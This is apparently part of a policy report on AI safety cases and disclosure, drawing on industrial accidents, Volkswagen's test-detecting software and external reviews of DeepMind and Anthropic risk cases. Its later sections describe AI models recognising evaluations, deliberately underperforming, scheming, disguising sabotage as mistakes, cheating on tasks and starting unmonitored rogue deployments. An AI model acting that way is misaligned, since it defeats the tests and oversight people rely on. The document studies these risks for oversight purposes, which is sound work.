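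The regulator could ban all such mixtures, but as Singh and colleagues show, it would then also exclude some companies that comply. The result assumes that companies weigh the expected profit from a licence against the cost of entering the market, so it hardly applies to careless developers. A safety case for the mixed system would have to explain why random routing was acceptable, and a competent reviewer would probably object.

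### Where the models mislead

In the persuasion model, the regulator knows which test the developer chose and learns the result, which is more openness than safety cases provide. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if the developer could conceal results, as long as the regulator knew which test had been run and could verify whatever the developer reported. They also prove that no other way of communicating would benefit the developer more. The 60% approval rate is therefore the highest the developer can achieve, provided that the regulator understands the situation correctly.

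Developers who write safety cases don't usually commit in advance to a set of tests or to publishing the results, so a regulator may well misjudge the evidence. Suppose each developer runs the lenient test five times with small changes and reports only a pass. If the results are independent, 94% of unsafe models will pass at least once. A regulator that believes each developer ran the test once will think an approved model has a 50% chance of being safe, when the true figure is 31%. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they enrol patients. AI developers could similarly register evaluations before running them.

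Some developers may also report a pass whatever the test found. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which a central bank sometimes replaces its official report with whatever message a political leader wants. If one in five developers in the original example always reported a pass, the others could keep the regulator's approval only if their test passed at most 2/7 of unsafe models, instead of 3/7. If more than 3/7 of developers always reported a pass, a rational regulator would reject everyone, including honest developers with perfect tests and safe models. Honest developers therefore benefit when false reports are caught.

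Real regulators may not be this rational. Grossman's buyer assumes that an unlabeled box is empty, but an official who refused approval because information was missing might have to defend the decision in court. Officials may also trust a company they have worked with for years. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe weakens firms' incentive to disclose. If a few large customers accept a vague safety case, the developer has less reason to write a clear one for anybody else. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is safe, either, although every calculation here starts from such a figure.

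All three models also treat the system being tested as passive. A frontier AI may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, so a developer could design a revealing test in good faith and still get a misleading result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes using game theory to scrutinise safety cases based on evaluations, but its strategic player is the AI. In its setup, an evaluator tests one copy of the AI and then decides whether to deploy another, and in a well-designed test the AI can't tell whether it is being tested or deployed. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) similarly uses Bayesian persuasion to model an AI that chooses what information reaches a human user.

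The models fit negligent developers least well, because those developers are not optimising anything. A careless team reuses last year's test or accepts the default settings rather than calculating that its test should pass 3/7 of unsafe models, so the error could be smaller than that or much larger. A higher approval threshold may not improve the test either if nobody at the company has worked out how the threshold relates to the test's error rate.

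A developer can end up with lenient tests through carelessness as well as by design. When a test delays a launch, people complain and managers ask whether it is necessary, while a test that every model passes attracts no attention and stays in use. After a few releases, the developer may have a set of lenient tests that its staff will sincerely defend.

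## What other industries learned from checklists, fixed tests and safety cases

Inquiries, prosecutions and medical studies have documented in detail how some organizations in older industries responded to rules and tests, which adds evidence to what economic models suggest AI developers might do. Four cases are especially useful for AI: an oil platform under detailed government rules, a military aircraft with a safety case, a carmaker facing a standard emissions test, and hospitals that had to use a checklist.

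### Why offshore oil moved to safety cases

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and flammable liquid escaped where the valve had been. The platform had walls designed to hold back an oil fire, but the first explosion broke through them.

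The Department of Energy regulated offshore platforms at the time through detailed rules and inspections. Such rules have the same weakness as a fixed question list, because officials have to decide in advance what matters on every platform. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a British guide for people who write safety cases, describes how regulators used to write rules like these after each accident, prescribing a specific solution to a known risk, and could not keep up with new technology.

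In 1974 Britain passed a law that began to replace prescriptive rules with broad goals, but crucial regulations under it never applied offshore. According to The Independent, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, concluded that the department's approach had held back offshore safety by "many years". The fatal weakness on the platform was how one shift told the next which equipment was out of use. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster without discovering how poor these handovers were.

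Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Cullen also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land, to take over the regulation of offshore safety. The new regulations followed in 1992, and operators had fully implemented them by November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

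The reform made operators responsible for finding hazards on their own platforms. Cullen described a safety case as a way for an operator to demonstrate safety "to itself" and part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. This was a sensible response to what had gone wrong, because operators knew their equipment and shift patterns better than any official did.

It is much harder to say how many lives safety cases have saved offshore, because Britain changed the regulator at about the same time and a new prescriptive rule in 1989 required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. Gas from connected pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha, so these valves would have made a repeat less deadly even without safety cases. Mansfield (1992) expected goal-setting regulations to supplement the prescriptive ones, so the offshore record is evidence for a combination of the two.

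### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew received a fire warning. The aircraft exploded within a few more minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a compartment containing a very hot air duct.

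The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes of the accident in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before the accident. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

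Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because much of it came from a different design or easier conditions. British Aerospace had added the permanent refuelling system in about 1989, and the RAF had been using the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings. Fuel leaks were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

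The writers thought they were documenting something they already knew, so they made errors they would have found by looking at the aircraft or its maintenance records. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of these errors.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition or use of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
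| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surfaces of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

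The people best placed to correct these errors worked at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based. None of them helped write the case, and very few knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a talk given at a conference of nuclear engineers. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the case.

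BAE Systems also left the case unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of fire from the hot-air duct, Hazard H73, was in both groups. The executive summary of the review, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how two sets of reviewers failed to catch this. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge, and its project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the open hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable".

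This was mainly negligence. Haddon-Cave found incompetence and complacency in all three organisations, and no sign that anyone knew the aircraft was likely to catch fire. But the review also found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open. This is a borderline case of deception, because BAE Systems was hiding unfinished work rather than a known fault. It was very easy to detect, since anyone who read the reports would have seen nearly half the hazards marked "open". BAE Systems (2009) expressed deep regret for the deaths and said it had already applied the lessons of its mistakes.

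A fixed question list might have done no better. If a list had required the authors to state whether the compartment had fire suppression, they would have answered yes, because they believed it did. An inspector who looked inside the compartment would have found the mistake under either system.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to emphasise managing risk instead of assuming safety. It also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write the cases instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A frontier AI developer that writes its own safety case is in the manufacturer's position, and the people its model might harm have no more say in it than the crews at Kinloss did.

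These problems also arose outside the military. Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms, later led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses at the inquiry complained that rail companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors checked whether a company was following its case but seldom asked whether the case was adequate.

### How Volkswagen recognised the test

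American regulators required new diesel cars to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. They tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's cars passed, and from the 2009 model year the company sold about half a million of them in the United States as clean diesels.

The cars contained software that detected when they were being tested. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, it monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, the car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

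Researchers exposed this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean under strict rules. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit three cars with portable measuring equipment and drive them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

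Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its diesels for the next year without an adequate explanation. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

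This was deception, and it made the test almost useless for these cars. A clean car and one of Volkswagen's would both pass, so the multiplier from a pass was about 1. Measuring on the road worked because the engineers recorded the same pollutant under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. They also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can obtain a car.

American rules also required manufacturers to disclose any software that altered how the emissions controls worked, and Volkswagen left this software out of its applications. This compulsory question did not expose the cheating, but it made Volkswagen's silence illegal, as models of strategic disclosure would predict.

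Volkswagen could have cited its excellent laboratory emissions results in a safety case. A competent reviewer would have asked why the cars should perform the same way on the road, and Volkswagen would have had to provide road measurements, fabricate them or refuse to provide any. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the cars to recognise the test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it.

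### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the instruments and sponges.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They recorded patient outcomes before and after the hospitals introduced it. Local teams trained the staff, and researchers observed operations.

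Ontario introduced surgical checklists on a much larger scale. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, but did not require standard training. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

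| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The death rate nearly halved in the trial, but in Ontario the change was small enough to be due to chance. The statistical range for Ontario runs from a reduction of about 20% in the odds of death to an increase of 3%. The checklist may still have had a worthwhile effect there, but the range excludes one close to the effect in the trial.

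One explanation is that many teams in Ontario did not really use the checklist. The surgeon and patient safety expert Lucian Leape considered this the likely reason in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the study. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations. In the trial, observers found that staff carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34% before the checklist. The two figures measure different things, but it seems unlikely that busy hospitals with no standard training did so much better than the trial hospitals.

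Another explanation is that the checklist caused only part of the improvement seen in the trial. The hospitals also received training and a lot of attention, and Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that care was improving anyway. There were few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. At the trial's four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, while at the other four it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

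The explanations are compatible, and better evidence suggests that the checklist can help. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell there too, and the random order makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. So Leape is probably at least partly right that how staff use the list matters a great deal.

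The near-perfect compliance figures are worrying for anyone relying on a question list, because hospitals could report them whether a team had stopped to check each item or one nurse had ticked every box afterwards. Filling in the list afterwards is closer to negligence than deception, since nobody need have lied about a known danger. The surgical checklist also has an advantage over ALTAI, because a team that finds it has forgotten the antibiotics can give them straight away. A developer that discovers from a question that it has never tested for a hazard may need months to fix the problem and have to delay a launch.

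### Whether arguing for safety creates bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson, whose papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, would rather have engineers look for ways a system could cause harm.

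The bias may spread to reviewers. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary. If so, more unsafe systems would pass while the pass rate for safe ones stayed the same, so detection power would fall even if everyone were honest.

Peter Ladkin, replying in the same thread (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, 2014), wondered why the engineers who assess civil aircraft "don't suffer from [confirmation bias] in spades". They also review evidence from companies seeking approval, although civil aviation relies much more on prescribed standards. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, makes a similar point from experience. Some companies present the same evidence for the same equipment to both safety-case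 assessors and civil aviation assessors, and the writer saw no systematic difference in how the two groups approached it.

In another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), the writer was willing to accept that approval might go wrong more often under safety cases than under prescribed measures, at least in the American oil industry, but did not think "confirmation bias" was the right name for the reason. The writer argued that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the safety argument for them is badly flawed, so finding flaws in the argument does not prove that a system is dangerous.

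*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) comes from the University of York, where much of the safety case method originated. It rejects criticisms that assume engineers write the case only at the end of development, but considers the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research that describes producing a safety case without this bias as extremely difficult, or even impossible.

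Leveson's critics rely mostly on professional experience, which is weak evidence here because a biased assessor would not notice the bias. The Nimrod safety case fits her account well, since the people who wrote it were sure the aircraft was safe before they started. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that nobody read the reports. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could plant a hazard in a system, have some engineers argue that the system is safe and others look for ways it could fail, and count how many in each group find the hazard.

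Question lists have this problem too. Kleczewski and Strowel made much the same complaint about ALTAI, where the people who chose a procedure also judge whether it is suitable.

### Errors in real safety arguments

Reviewers can also miss faulty reasoning when they do read a case. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found eight publicly available safety arguments and examined three whose reasoning people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers separately read each one and marked reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a final list.

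They found 29 fallacies in a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in a preliminary case for European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. In the first case, four statements were meant to support the claim that there was enough evidence that flight crew training was well designed, but only one was relevant. The other three established that people had specified various parts of the training, which a critic of ALTAI would recognise as an answer about procedure. The case for European airspace included arguments that each region was safe but did not consider how controllers hand aircraft over from one region to the next.

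Of the 45 fallacies on the final lists, one reviewer had found 27 and the other 26, but both had found only 8. Each of them alone would have missed about 40%. Ecologists use the overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate animal populations, and the same method gives a rough estimate of 88 fallacies in total (27 × 26 / 8), nearly twice the number the reviewers found.

That estimate is rough, because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring error, which reduced the overlap. Without that category of error, the estimated total is still about twice the number the reviewers found. If the same is true of AI safety cases, one careful reader is not enough, and reviewers with different backgrounds would be more useful than several with the same training.

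Greenwell and colleagues judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. An argument with 29 fallacies can still have a true conclusion, and false test results can support an argument that has none. Their list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for leaves out the malicious fallacies from earlier lists, because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain "willful attempts at deception". The list therefore helps reviewers catch careless developers, but a deceptive developer could easily write a valid argument from selected facts.

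### Have safety cases been shown to work?

NASA sponsored two reviews of the evidence on assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviewed methods for evaluating them. The same researchers wrote the second review, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017).

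Habli and colleagues report that Rinehart and colleagues extracted seven claims about assurance cases in the later review. The claims are that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better, organise information better, suit modern certification problems, offer an efficient route to certification, provide a practical way to establish due diligence, and succeed "where suitable". The last claim is almost impossible to disprove, because anyone can call an unsuccessful use unsuitable. None of the seven is that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents.

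The evidence for these claims is also thin. According to Habli and colleagues, Rinehart and colleagues relied entirely on published literature and interviews in which people described their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic research. Reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Practitioners often speak well of safety cases, which suggests that they find the work useful. But their praise is weak evidence that safety cases improve safety, because the Nimrod team would probably have praised its own safety case in 2005.

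Scoring safety cases does not fill the gap. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method for calculating confidence in a case would give trustworthy results in practice. People who propose such methods usually show that one gives a plausible answer in a worked example, but they seldom test it against systems whose safety is already known. The European pilot of ALTAI did not include such a test either.

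Habli and colleagues point out, fairly, that most safety activities lack this kind of evidence. Major accidents are rare, companies don't share their safety cases, and no company would pay to develop the same aircraft twice under different rules. They think it is better to ask whether and when safety cases do more good than other uses of the same money and effort. Detailed mandatory standards are one credible alternative.

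They also want researchers to study how safety cases have their effect, for example by checking whether engineers understand a system better after writing one. If that understanding is the main benefit, a safety case written for a developer by consultants or an AI model may lose most of its value, even if every sentence in it is true.

Safety cases seem like a reasonable idea, but nobody has properly tested them yet. The surgical checklist has a stronger research record because hospitals perform many similar operations and can count deaths within weeks. That record supports the careful use of a checklist in surgery, but it is not evidence for lists in general.

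### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case knew that fuel burns and that hot pipes ignite it, but they failed to apply this knowledge to one compartment. Experts still disagree about whether some frontier AI hazards, such as scheming, are real dangers in current models, and about how to recognise them. A careful team could follow all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations and still miss a kind of hazard that nobody has seen cause harm.

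AI developers also have fewer records to check their claims against. Maintenance logs contradicted the claim that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. The developer of Larch has no similar log for checking whether real intrusions are easier than its test tasks, and criminals who use the model successfully are unlikely to report doing so. Developers cannot use experience to confirm that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million.

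Engineers could expose Volkswagen's cheating because they could measure emissions in the same units in the laboratory and on the road. AI testers have no measure as clear for most risks. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only when the regulator seemed likely to use its power to keep the next year's cars off the market. The EU's AI Office has had comparable powers over AI models only since August 2026, so it has had far less time to learn how to use them.

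The human failings probably carry over to AI better than the technical lessons do. A developer whose last few models caused no known disaster may easily assume that the next one is safe anyway. It would have less reason to assume this than the Nimrod team, which had 30 years of experience with one type of aircraft. A frontier developer may have only a few months with each model, and it builds the next one to do things the last one could not.

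AI is easier to check in one respect. Each Nimrod had worn differently, but every copy of a model version is the same, and testers can run it thousands of times without putting a crew at risk. Outsiders can test a released model through an ordinary account, much as the engineers in West Virginia tested cars on ordinary roads. They can't do this with a model that the developer hasn't released, including one it uses only internally.

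## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' cases

Outsiders who cannot test a model can still examine its developer's argument that it is safe. Two groups have done this in depth for frontier models. One reviewed DeepMind's scheming case with almost no help from the company. The other, the research organisation METR, reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments and saw a good deal of unpublished material. Both groups found serious faults in the arguments, but neither found that a model was too dangerous to use or that a developer had deliberately hidden a fact.

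### Four person-months on one case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

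Each member first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, worked out how a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. To counter confirmation bias, they followed Leveson's approach of setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers found it hard to work out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had set no threshold for "severe harm", so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees run services such as Search, Android and Chrome. The difference matters because a model that could do little damage in a small research team might do a great deal in a company that updates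 billions of phones. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" included the tools, memory and other software that people might connect to it.

The claim also varied within the paper. In DeepMind's diagram the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the abstract it was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so. Most of the text was about harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram covered severe harm of any kind. Anyone who read only the diagram might think DeepMind had ruled out misuse as well.

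DeepMind's claim about stealth depended on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' most damaging finding was that DeepMind offered only the short comparison with employees to support this premise, with no worked examples or case studies. The reviewers also read the papers DeepMind cited on situational awareness and found that they showed, at most, that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, which is a weaker claim than DeepMind's.

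The reviewers then looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls and into a system with a lot of power without anyone needing stealth.

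These examples weaken the premise, but they don't show that Gemini could have done anything similar. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents. DeepMind could reply that a scheming model has to cause harm on purpose and hide its intention. But a model could disguise sabotage as an ordinary mistake, which might take much less skill than DeepMind assumed.

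### How much the tests supported

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's test results by comparing likelihoods, as Assurance 2.0 recommends, and graded them on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Gemini's poor results gave moderate support to the claim that it could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, that Gemini lacked stealth or situational awareness in real use. Under the odds formula, these results should raise the odds of safety only a little.

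The reviewers did not publish numbers, because the likelihoods were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two who did the grading said that the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades were not directly useful.

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion:

- **The tests.** DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini deliberately did badly, the awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.
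- **Human oversight.** AI systems work faster than employees and in larger numbers, and many copies can share one flaw. The people checking them get tired, ignore frequent alerts and trust automated output too much.
- **Missing evidence about the company.** Test results describe a model at one moment. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also want evidence about how the organisation builds and manages the system.

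The third has the widest consequences. If it is right, a safety case that relies only on tests of the finished model cannot justify using a model that could cause severe harm, however good the tests are.

### What a first reading caught

The reviewers compared their initial notes with their final results. Taken together, the notes already contained many of the faults the reviewers later described in detail. Members with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering found more faults. Everyone could see at this early stage that the case was incomplete.

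The structured work, which took another six weeks, turned these doubts into arguments that DeepMind could answer. It produced the counter-examples, the evidence grades and a list of ways a model could cause harm, including ordinary unreliability with no scheming at all. But the method also let some good points drop. When the team went back to its first notes, it found four that nobody had followed up:

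- DeepMind considered whether Gemini could scheme, but not how inclined it was to do so.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have part of it.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called its argument one about inability, yet relied on human oversight, which belongs to an argument about control.

The comparison between structured and unstructured review is not clean, because the same people did both, did not count the doubts at each stage, and had spent the previous week studying the method. Still, it suggests that several experienced people reading independently for a few days could find many of the serious faults. That fits with the older study of safety arguments, in which two careful reviewers mostly found different fallacies.

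The review took four person-months and produced one round of comments, with no reply from DeepMind. The reviewers say that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. An early rejection saves reviewers time only if the developer has to respond to it.

### What Anthropic showed METR

METR had much better access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft of the risk report, an internal team's critique and sample data from its tests. The draft argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe.

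METR's review of Anthropic's developer-written case also included a fixed question list, a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny, much like the one METR had used for OpenAI's GPT-5. One item concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a developer penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to stop writing about it while still deceiving.

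Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The checklist had produced a specific answer, but METR found the mistake only by following up on it. In a self-assessment like ALTAI, the wrong answer would probably have gone uncorrected.

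The error looks like carelessness, since Anthropic corrected its answer after investigating. A deceptive company could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had few ways to contradict it. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up its training.

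Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

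Anthropic also told METR privately that its test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that reward power-seeking, had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of the unscanned tasks. METR's published review made both problems public, but METR had learned of them from Anthropic rather than finding them itself.

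### A missing answer counted as a no

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the most serious weakness. It examined the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's relevant tests that those tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

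The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested the expected result; one table, for example, covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

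Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. According to METR's March review, three thought replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

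METR had discussed the same survey in March and criticised the follow-ups, but at the time it accepted that all five people had changed their answers. It learned about the missing one only later, in correspondence with Anthropic. A competent reviewer with good access can therefore miss a simple counting error the first time.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and the public had used it for months without credible reports of it doing so. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this outside evidence.

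Months of public use are a reasonable basis for judging Opus 4.6, but a developer could not use such evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it comes only after release. A model kept for internal work never produces it. METR also noted that AI could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
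|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Research automated by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Time METR took | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions on METR's list of faults | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential material | Redaction and a veto | Redaction and a veto |
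| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but on other evidence |

Anthropic never used its veto and required only one change, the rewording of a minor point in March. METR wants to remove the veto from future agreements. A veto makes a published review less reassuring even if the developer never uses it, because readers cannot know whether the developer has blocked other reviews.

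The reviews mainly changed what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic (2025) says its edits after the first review focused on clarifying the existing situation rather than adding safeguards. A developer can remove many faults from a reviewer's list by rewriting a paragraph, so a shorter list is not evidence of a safer model. METR did also recommend practical changes. In March, for example, it suggested monitoring close to 100% of internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of 10%.

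Even three weeks is a long time at the current pace of development. When METR finished the third review at the end of April, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### When the reviewer writes the assessment

In all of these reviews, the developer had chosen what to argue. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose the question and wrote the answer itself. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

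Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and information about how the company used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that was hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR's answer is less comforting than Anthropic's "very low", though the two are compatible because a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. A developer free to choose its own claim probably would not lead with METR's. The report has an advantage of fixed lists, since one outside body asked every company the same question, and it avoids their main weakness because the companies did not grade themselves.

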